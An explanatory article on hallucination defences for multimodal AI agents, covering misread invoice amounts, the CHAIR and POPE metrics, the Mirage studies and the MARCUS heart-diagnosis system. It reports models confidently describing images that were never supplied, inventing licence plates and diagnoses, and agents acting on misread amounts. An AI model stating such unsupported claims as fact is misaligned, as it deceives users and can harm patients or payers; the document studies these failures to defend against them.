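# Hallucination defences for multimodal language model agents

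## What hallucination means for a model that sees, hears and acts

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This procedure does not check the output against the world, and the output sometimes presents false or unsupported claims as fact, which researchers call hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the research on text models by stage: causes, detection, correction and prevention.

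A multimodal agent is a model that takes in images, audio or video, chooses actions or calls software tools, and sees the results over several steps. A hallucination is a claim that the agent states as fact but that its input, its tools' results or the world does not support. A single hallucination about an image, a sound, a video or a screen is called an unsupported claim. A defence is any method that makes unsupported claims rarer, catches them, or stops the agent from acting on them.

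### Errors about the world and errors about the input

An answer can depart from the supplied input and still be true of the world, or follow the input and be false. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual terms: a factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct about the world but unfaithful to the passage.

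Liu and colleagues argue that settling such cases requires first stating a reference world $W$ that fixes what is true, a view $V$ of what the model can observe of $W$, and a policy $P$ for deciding which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim $c$ in an answer to input $x$ then gets a value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For an agent looking at a bill on a screen, $W$ is the bill, $V$ is the screenshot, and $P$ gives the bill precedence over the model's priors about what bills contain.

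Their definition excludes claims whose truth is unknown. That is reasonable for grading answers, but an agent about to pay an amount it cannot confirm is in nearly as much trouble as one about to pay a wrong amount. The broader term "unsupported" therefore suits agents better.

### How a picture becomes tokens, and why expectation can beat it

A vision-language model is a language model with an added visual encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design. The encoder cuts the image into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies each square's list of pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector, then adds a code for the square's position. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then updates each vector with information from all the others to produce visual tokens. A small network often converts these tokens to the language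 model's format, and the language model processes them alongside the user's text. Audio has a separate encoder, which also converts it into vectors.

The model then writes its answer according to

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) = \prod_{k} P(w_k \mid w_{<k}, \text{image}),$$

where the image enters as its visual tokens, $w_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token and $w_{<k}$ stands for the tokens already written. Every word depends on the picture and also on all the words before it.

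A screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels makes 80 × 50 = 4,000 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Smaller squares keep more detail but lengthen the sequence and require more computing, so designers compromise on the size. A small printed digit may fall inside a single square, and a 1 differs from a 7 by a stroke a few pixels long.

The language model also has a language prior, which is what it expects from text alone. When the visual signal is faint or this expectation is very strong, the most likely next word can be the one the text would suggest without the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an early system, which captioned a photograph as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. A separate model given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only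 the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl.

Much larger models make the same kind of mistake. For *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures in which the second contradicts what people would expect, for instance by showing an animal with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the originals and 46.7% on the altered versions. On 51.3% of the altered versions it gave the answer that would normally be correct, and it was hardly ever vague. The test is harsh because the prompt mentioned the usual fact before asking the question. The models tested are also older than today's best.

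However, a model's prior does not always override what is in the image. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tracked predictions through the layers of models shown images such as a blue strawberry. The early layers favoured the memorised colour, but the visible colour overtook it in the middle and late layers and became the final prediction. The outcome probably depends a good deal on image quality. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of old Uruguayan documents, supports this view, arguing that the knowledge of language that helps a model read a clean scan may become a liability on a degraded page.

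### One wrong digit, followed to the bank

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills takes a screenshot of an invoice for 1,480 euros. It misreads the amount as 7,480, types that into the bank's form and presses "Pay".

In tests on real receipts, *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that models confused 1 and 7 in invoice numbers, the field with the most errors for both models analysed. It also found that models invented values to make the items on an invoice add up to the total.

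Lin and colleagues describe an agent as a loop that updates a belief state $b_t$, its running picture of a situation it cannot observe directly. The agent forms a plan from this belief and a goal $g$, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, and turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The true state of the world changes to $s_{t+1}$, which the agent perceives as $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$. It writes the action and observation to memory, then uses that memory to update its belief. Because perception depends partly on the old belief, an agent that already expects 7,480 may read that number on a blurred confirmation page.

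| Stage | The invoice | Where a defence can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The visual tokens for "1,480" fit "7,480" about as well | Enlarge the region; change how the model uses the image |
| Claim | "The amount due is 7,480 euros" | Compare with a text reader or the order; decline if they differ |
| Plan | Enter 7,480, then press "Pay" | Test the plan against spending limits and past bills |
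| Action | The click sends the money | Hold the click until outside evidence or a person confirms the amount |
| Memory | "Invoice settled, 7,480 euros" | Keep the screenshot with the entry, so that someone can trace the fault |

After the first row, the plan follows from the claim and the click carries out the plan, so a check of the agent's reasoning would find little wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from a planning error, in which the agent has the facts right but chooses badly. For example, the agent could have read 1,480 correctly and still paid it twice without hallucinating.

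Payment failures of that second sort are common. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs failed, and 119 of those involved a money error. The largest group, 55 runs, consisted mainly of duplicate payments. The best current models did far better than average. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every calculation and budget task and 96.2% of the tasks with adversarial sellers. A low payment failure rate is therefore some evidence that an agent is careful with money overall, but only weak evidence that it perceives images accurately.

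The memory entry matters because later steps build on it. A budget forecast may use the figure, and next month's correct bill may look suspiciously small. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of agent security, treats this growth of small early errors over many steps as one of six basic weaknesses of agents. Agents do little to stop it unprompted. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, all five models examined spent almost none of their effort detecting and fixing their own mistakes.

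### Four defences that came from text

Retrieval searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this enlarges the view $V$. It works only if someone has written the fact down, the search finds it, and the model reads it correctly. Liu and colleagues credit retrieval with large gains on factual questions but expect much less from it where the truth is the current state of a program or a web page.

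Self-consistency samples several answers from the model and keeps the most frequent one. Its benefit depends on the errors being independent. If five answers are each right with probability 0.8 and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five fail on the same inputs, accuracy stays at 80% and their agreement is misleading.

A model can also verify its own claims. Lin and colleagues describe self-questioning, in which an agent asks and answers a checking question about each statement in its own reasoning. The method assumes that checking a claim is easier than producing it, and that the second look is better than the first, or at least different. A text model checking a summary has a fair chance of success because its input still contains the exact source text.

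Abstention means declining to answer or act, or asking for what is missing. It depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. Training can work against this. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, because a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. They also object that an agent that misses the "Submit" button on a page may honestly report that it does not know how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

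### What changes when the evidence is an image

All four methods assume that the model can read any evidence it is given. A retrieved sentence reaches the model exactly as written, but the amount on a screenshot reaches it only through the encoder, so the model has to read the amount from the image before the defence can use it as evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, looking more closely, by adding crops and enlarged views of the relevant region. On altered pictures, the better of the two views raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. For six openly available models, the best result ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 5.7. The researchers already knew which regions were important, but an agent choosing where to zoom would not.

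Agreement between repeated readings is also weaker evidence, because five readings of one blurred digit all use the same encoder. Cheques are a good test of agreement because each states its amount in both figures and words. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, found that models can return matching amounts when the cheque's own entries disagree (a blank entry counts as zero), so a routine that compares the two fields does not detect the error. Confidence scores were not a reliable warning either. In such cases the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.93.

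A second model that checks the first may make the same visual errors, and a model can even describe an image that nobody supplied, which researchers call a mirage. Lin and colleagues, in their overview of methods by type of error, mark self-verification as unexplored for errors of perception, though they find work with outside validators. A verifier that gets the facts in a different way is more promising. For example, the accessibility tree, the structured list of screen elements that software provides for screen readers, may contain the invoice amount as plain text. The tree won't help if the invoice is a scanned image. In that case, a text reader that links each figure to its place on the page at least makes the figure checkable, a benefit that *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes to this kind of grounding.

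Abstention carries over better than the other defences if the model learns to recognise an unreadable region. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) trained models to decline to answer about such regions, using 2,000 examples from damaged identity cards, receipts and invoices. But the 1 in the running example might be sharp, in which case a model that misreads it has no visible sign that it should abstain.

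An agent can also act on a hallucination, for example by clicking a button that sends a payment. A reader can doubt a wrong sentence in a chat and ask again, but a bank may not be able to recall a transfer. Many checks in text systems run after each step, which is too late to stop a payment. Evidence gates therefore hold back an action until something outside the model supports it.

### CHAIR and POPE

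Two measures shaped the early study of visual hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR for image captions in 2018. It has a version that counts objects and one that counts sentences:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

In one example, a system wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. CHAIR$_i$, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, is 0.33 because one of the three objects is invented. CHAIR$_s$, the share of sentences containing an invented object, is 1 because the caption's only sentence contains one. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a correct caption scored 0.54. In tests on the standard split of the data, between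 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the system. CHAIR covers only the 80 types of object labelled in the MSCOCO image collection.

The share of captions with an invented object proved a weak measure when models began to write at length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA first for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description", and the share rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can also improve its score by describing less, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) also reports F1 to reveal captions that avoid errors only by leaving things out.

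Li and colleagues proposed POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear together with those in the picture. A model that always says "yes" finds every object that is there, so its recall is 100%, but its accuracy is only 50%. Early models behaved almost this way. When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA said "yes" 95.4% of the time and answered 54.4% of the questions correctly.

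CHAIR and POPE are dated, but researchers still use them. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), for example, reports results on both for LLaVA-1.5 and two other old models. POPE also relies on images with labelling errors, and when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected these, the ranking of models shifted noticeably.

The larger difficulty for agents is that these measures count only objects. The sentence "A laptop shows an invoice for 7,480 euros" earns a perfect CHAIR score because the only MSCOCO object it mentions, the laptop, is really there. POPE would test whether the model can tell that there is a laptop. Neither measure covers the amount or the click that follows. CHAIR would penalise an invented bench but not an invented invoice, because invoices are not among its 80 object types.

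Two other figures, the unsafe action rate and benign success, come closer. The unsafe action rate measures how often the agent acts on tasks where acting would be wrong. Benign success measures how often it completes legitimate tasks with the defence switched on. If an agent should refuse 20 out of 100 payments but makes 5 of those 20, its unsafe action rate is 25%. If it completes 72 of the other 80, its benign success is 90%. Both figures are necessary because an agent that never pays anything has a perfect unsafe action rate of zero.

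### Two meanings of "agent-based defence"

Xu and colleagues judge that research applying defences against multimodal hallucination to agents "is still limited", and they call for "agent-based" defences. In their passage on multimodal hallucination, they name two methods, both of which improve descriptions. HallE-Control regulates how far a model draws on knowledge from its training when it describes an image, and Volcano makes a model criticise and revise its own answer about a picture. Xu and colleagues' catalogue of defences for agents consists almost entirely of methods for text. They drew mainly on literature from 2022 to 2025, so their judgement best describes that period.

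In their survey, Lin and colleagues found more methods for detecting perception errors, such as a misread image, than for detecting errors of memory or of communication between agents. They also found that most studies examined a single pass through the agent's loop, so few tested what happens several steps after an error.

The phrase "agent-based defence" can mean a defence that protects an agent, such as a rule that blocks the "Pay" button until the amount on the screen matches the purchase order. This kind of defence does not need a second model. The phrase can also mean a defence in which agents do the checking, as when several models debate whether a caption fits a photograph. The multi-agent debates that Xu and colleagues describe are of this second type, and they deal with text. A second agent that inspects the invoice before the first one pays fits both meanings. A debate over a caption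 that nobody will act on fits only the second, and its success is weak evidence that the method would have stopped a wrong payment.

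## Answers about missing images: the Mirage tests and the MARCUS heart-diagnosis system

A multimodal agent may receive a question about an image without the image itself, because an upload failed, the user forgot the attachment, or a program forwarded the question without the file. The model should reply that it has no image. Often it describes one anyway, an error called a mirage.

The term comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study that distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucinations. A model that adds a bench to its description of a real photograph gets one detail wrong, while a model that describes a nonexistent photograph is wrong about there being a photograph at all. A mirage is still a hallucination in the broad sense, because no input supports the description. The answer can nevertheless be true. A model that reports no fracture without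 having an X-ray will be right whenever the bone is intact.

### Phantom-0: 200 questions without pictures

Phantom-0 consists of 200 open questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. Asadi and colleagues sent the questions without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

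The study covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but in the study the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than an older one.

The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the correct textbook features for that tissue.

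Small changes in wording had large effects. Developers often instruct a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, hoping this will make it examine the image more carefully. Given this instruction, most models produced mirages on 90 to 100% of the questions. The companies' consumer apps detected the missing image more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that other software uses, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. This is a problem for agents, which usually reach their models through an API, where a program may add such a line whether or not the file got through.

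Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, including a skin photograph and a heart trace. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often overall. Because every prompt stated that there was one attachment, the experiment shows what the model invents once it assumes an image, but does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

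OpenAI had already described a similar test when it announced GPT-5 in August 2025, using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the images removed. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did much worse on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and since a single added sentence can push a model's rate above 90%, a low rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

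### Benchmark scores that survive without the images

Researchers can also take the images out of an ordinary benchmark and see how far the score falls. Removing one kind of input in this way, to find out whether the answer depended on it, is modality ablation. Asadi and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

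They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing also earns points. The study used 430 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about radiology images. A model that scores 75% with the images would still score about 50%, or two-thirds as much, by guessing at random without them.

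Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts from a later part of the study contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images. The model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Still, 32.1% is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

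The study's most extreme result came from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters and no visual encoder. The researchers removed all the images from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, and trained the model on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On test questions it had not seen in training, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

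The result is good evidence that the wording of the questions and options contains enough clues for a model to outscore a specialist. It doesn't show that the small model knows radiology, because the model had practised on this benchmark's style of question and the radiologists had not. A hospital that chose its software by this benchmark could select a program that cannot process images.

To test whether the larger models were just guessing, Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same questions with two different prompts, both without images. The first prompt was the ordinary question. The second added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, accuracy was higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 subject categories, lower in five and equal in two.

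The researchers suspect that when a model assumes an image exists, it works differently and picks up hidden regularities in the questions. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The extra sentence may simply make the model more cautious. Either way, asking a model to guess, a common way for benchmark builders to find questions that need no image, will miss some of those questions. A defence that compares answers with and without the image should therefore not tell the model that the image is missing.

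### B-Clean and its side effects

B-Clean is the study's procedure for repairing an existing benchmark $B$. Each of the $n$ models under comparison first answers every question without images. If $B_i$ is the set of questions that model $i$ gets right, the cleaned benchmark is

$$B_{\text{clean}} = B \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n).$$

The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to reduce MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240, MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428, and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, from 2,000 to 514.

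| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Correct with images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
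| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scores highest with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks. This suggests that it benefits more from the images than the other two do, which the ordinary score alone would not show.

Chance accounts for a good part of MicroVQA's drop from 1,042 questions to 240. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete those. A benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers would therefore still lose about half its questions.

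If each model's successes had been independent of the others', about 219 questions would have remained, which is close to the actual 240. The models' successes therefore overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. This is more consistent with text that rules out some of the options, leaving the models to guess among the rest, than with text that reveals the answer.

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance. One likely reason is that the cleaning removed every question the model had guessed correctly from the text alone. If the model keeps the same answers when it sees the images, it will be wrong on most of the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning. The procedure is meant for comparing the models that did take part, and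 their rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks.

### Two ways to produce a mirage

Cleaning up a benchmark's text can help only if the text is causing the problem, and *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that sometimes it isn't. The paper distinguishes textual bias from spurious images. In textual bias, the question makes one answer likely, and the model gives that answer without using the picture. With a spurious image, the question isn't enough to settle the answer, and the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

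They looked for traces of this inside two openly available models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They had each question reworded four times and collected answers with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes the text.

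The researchers trained a linear classifier on matched pairs of reworded VQA-RAD questions and tested it on separate examples, half of them mirage-like, so chance accuracy was 50%. It reached 72% for one model and 75% for the other. A classifier that received the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 96% and 97.4%, but it had an advantage because the researchers derived the labels from how similar the answers from those same two runs were. The 72% and 75% figures are better evidence, and they are still higher than the 59 to 62% reached by a classifier that used only the words of the answers.

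The case for two separate mechanisms rests on differences between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini classified the questions by whether a person would need the image to answer them. Among the mirage-like cases, the image was judged necessary for 98% on VQA-RAD, 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. On VQA-RAD, the models therefore often gave the same answer with and without the image even though the text offered little help. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and note that they have not shown causation. If they are right, B-Clean can remove the effects of textual bias from a benchmark but does not affect a model's spurious images.

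Ben-Levi and colleagues' labelling scheme also exposed a difficulty for any defence of this kind. Sometimes a model invents an image when it has none and gives a different answer when the real image is present. The new answer may come from looking at the image, or the image's presence may have prompted another invention. The researchers could not tell which, so they marked these cases as ambiguous and left them out.

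Other researchers replace the image instead of removing it. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, test models on medical questions with the real image, a blank one, and one shuffled in from elsewhere. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* explains the measures. The Visual Reliance Score is the fall in accuracy when the images are shuffled, and Image Sensitivity is how often the answer changes. The Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate covers cases where the model describes specific findings in its reasoning but gives the same answer whatever the image shows. This last measure is the closest to the problem in a working system, where an image is usually attached and the danger is that the model answers without using it.

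### How MARCUS checks an answer

*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for interpreting heart tests that carries out modality ablation while it works. It has three expert models, each with 3 billion parameters, one for electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity), one for ultrasound videos and one for magnetic resonance images. An orchestrator splits the doctor's question, sends each part to the right expert and combines the answers. The researchers trained the system on 13.5 million images and report 87 to 91% accuracy on ECGs, 67 to 86% on ultrasound and 85 to 88% on magnetic resonance. On cases that combine several tests, MARCUS scored 70%, while GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think scored 22 to 28%.

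The defence against mirages is in the orchestrator. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the project's software page, describes it as follows:

1. The orchestrator rewords the question three times, sends each version to the expert separately, and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question again without the image. If the expert is about as confident as before, the orchestrator flags a possible mirage.
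3. It computes a confidence score from the agreement among the reworded questions and the divergence between the answers with and without the image.
4. If the score is high, the system answers. If it is low, the system declines or adds a warning.

Suppose a doctor asks whether an ECG shows ST elevation, a raised stretch of the trace that can be a sign of a heart attack. With the trace, the expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 and "no" 0.15. Without the trace, it gives "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.70. AshleyLab describes the comparison only in words, but one simple measure of the distance between two such distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the total variation distance:

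$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.85-0.30| + |0.15-0.70|\big) = 0.55.$$

$D$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose the orchestrator answers only if $D$ is at least 0.2 and all three versions of the question produce the same answer. In this example it would answer "yes". If the upload had failed, the expert would have had no image in either case, $D$ would be close to 0, and the orchestrator would decline to answer.

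Rewording the question is a reasonable way to test for mirages in particular. Ben-Levi and colleagues could build their matched pairs only because slight rewording switched a model between the two kinds of behaviour on some questions. Disagreement between the answers is therefore a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as it can when it rereads a blurred digit.

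The check calls the expert at least four times, while a plain system calls it once. This is excessive for detecting an image that failed to arrive, since ordinary software can count the attachments before calling any model. The extra calls are worthwhile when the image is there but the expert's answer might not be based on it.

### What a mirage rate of zero measures

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, the project's guide to its tests, adds a rate of about 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These documents compare MARCUS with general-purpose models from other companies, not with its own experts working alone. Asadi and colleagues, who include several of the people behind MARCUS, write that the experts alone have mirage rates "comparable to the frontier models", but give no figure.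 Training on millions of heart images was evidently not enough to bring the rate to zero, so the improvement must come from the orchestrator.

The definition behind these figures is narrow. In the *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, a response counts as a mirage only if the model reports a finding such as ST elevation with the image, reports one without the image too, and the patient does not have it. The rate is

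$$\text{mirage rate} = \frac{\text{mirages}}{\text{questions whose true answer is negative}}.$$

The framework does not give the number of questions in the denominator. The number matters because a test of $n$ questions with no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That is 6% for 50 questions and 0.3% for 1,000.

Fifty is a realistic number of test questions here, even though the project's benchmark has 1.6 million. *MCQ Diagnostic Accuracy on Stanford ECG (test)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists 50 questions for MARCUS and GPT-5 and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports 88% accuracy for MARCUS, with a lower confidence limit of 78%, and 48% for GPT-5. Fifty questions would produce an interval about that wide. The gap between the models is large enough to be meaningful even in so small a sample, but supporting a claim that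 something never happens takes many more cases.

The main problem, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the defence and the measure use the same comparison. MARCUS withholds an answer if it is similar with and without the image, and the measure counts an error only if the answer is positive both with and without the image. The framework accurately describes the zero as achieved "by design". GPT-5 would presumably also score close to zero with the same filter. The result therefore shows that the filter works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the answers MARCUS does give come from the images.

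The definition also leaves out a dangerous kind of mirage, the invented normal result. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed nothing acute. A system that ignored a patient's ECG and reported a normal heart could miss a heart attack, but the framework would not count this because the invented finding has to be positive. Phantom-0 counts any confident description, so its rates are not comparable with the 38% for GPT-5 Thinking.

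The benchmark used to measure MARCUS's accuracy also raises questions. The project uses the name B-Clean for a much milder rule than the one in the Stanford study. The *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* treats a question as suspect only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answer it correctly without the image, whereas in the original procedure a correct answer from one model is enough. The framework reports that the cleaning, which also screens out poor images, removed 15 to 17% of the questions. AshleyLab reports that 60% were retained, which contradicts the framework's figure.

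The developers later changed some of the questions so that the correct answer is "None of the other options". This is now the correct answer to about half of the ultrasound questions and 67% of the magnetic resonance questions, so a program that always chose it would score 67% on the latter without any images. The question counts in the paper are from before this change. Anyone who uses the released version to test whether a model looks at images should first run it without them.

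### Misread images and answers the text already suggests

The four cases below use the same illustrative threshold of 0.2. They show what the check can and cannot separate.

| Case | "Yes" with the image | "Yes" without it | $D$ | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST elevation, read correctly | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Answer | Correct diagnosis |
| Normal trace, which the expert ignores | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Decline | False alarm avoided |
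| Electrical noise misread as ST elevation | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Answer | False alarm |
| ST elevation, in a patient whose symptoms already suggest it | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 | Decline | Correct diagnosis withheld |

The correct reading and the misreading have exactly the same numbers, so no threshold can distinguish them. The check shows that the image changed the answer, but finding out whether the change was an improvement requires another source of evidence.

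If the invoice agent misreads 1,480 euros as 7,480, the check lets the payment through, because a model asked for the amount due without the screenshot would almost never answer 7,480, so the two answers differ. The same check would stop an agent whose screenshot had failed to attach, as long as its invented answers varied or matched what it invents without an image. For amounts, names and account numbers, which can rarely be guessed from the text, the check therefore offers protection against missing images but hardly any against misread ones.

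The withheld diagnosis is a different kind of failure. If the text alone gives "yes" a probability of $q$, an expert that becomes certain of "yes" after seeing the image moves a distance of at most $1-q$. With a threshold of 0.2, the orchestrator therefore declines every true "yes" that the text already makes more than 80% likely. Such cases are common in medicine, since doctors order an ECG because the symptoms suggest a heart problem. A lower threshold would let through more of these answers, but also more answers that ignore the image.

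To help with this, the orchestrator could swap in a normal trace from another patient, much as Zafar and colleagues shuffle images between questions. An expert that relies on the trace should then change its answer to "no" even when the symptoms suggest a heart attack, while one that relies on the symptoms would keep its answer. The comparison still wouldn't catch the misreading, because the noise in the original trace is absent from the substitute, so the answer changes for the wrong reason.

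Some errors fall between ignoring an image and misreading it. Mercor (2026), a company that published its own tests of medical questions in June, describes models that settled on a diagnosis from the patient's written story and then interpreted the image to fit. In one case, four of six models reversed their diagnosis, although the image was readable throughout. MARCUS's check would catch this if the story alone produced an equally confident answer. But if the story makes a diagnosis 60% likely and a biased reading of the image raises that to 90%, the distance between the two is 0.3, and the answer passes as if the image had supplied independent support.

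How often MARCUS withholds a correct answer is therefore as important as its mirage rate. Asadi and colleagues write that the check preserves diagnostic accuracy, but the evaluation framework sorts multiple-choice answers into correct, incorrect and excluded, with no category for refusals. It excludes questions that are ambiguous or whose image is too poor to answer from. If refusals were also excluded, they would not count towards accuracy, which could look unchanged while the system answered fewer questions. Measuring benign success would reveal this, because every refusal of a legitimate question lowers it.

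MARCUS is an agent-based defence in the sense that one component checks the others by questioning them. Its tests end with an answer, so they don't measure whether the check prevents a wrong action. Asadi and colleagues warn that if a larger chain of agents loses an image, invented findings could pass into later reports and clinical decisions. A test of this would delete an image partway through a task and count how often the agent still orders a treatment or sends a report.

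Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. AshleyLab restricts MARCUS to research and to assisting clinical decisions, and says it does not replace medical judgement or devices cleared by the US regulator. The test questions come from existing reports at two Californian university hospitals. MARCUS has not yet had a prospective clinical trial, in which doctors would use it on new patients and researchers would follow the results. Such a trial would need to record refusals as well as errors, because a doctor who gets no answer about an urgent ECG still has to treat the patient.

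## Changing how a model uses an image: an attention method tested on tool calls

MARCUS only compares an expert's answers, so answers based on a misread image can pass its check as easily as those based on a correct reading. Other defences work inside the model and try to make misreading less likely. They need access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely provide through an API, so researchers mostly test these defences on small, openly available models.

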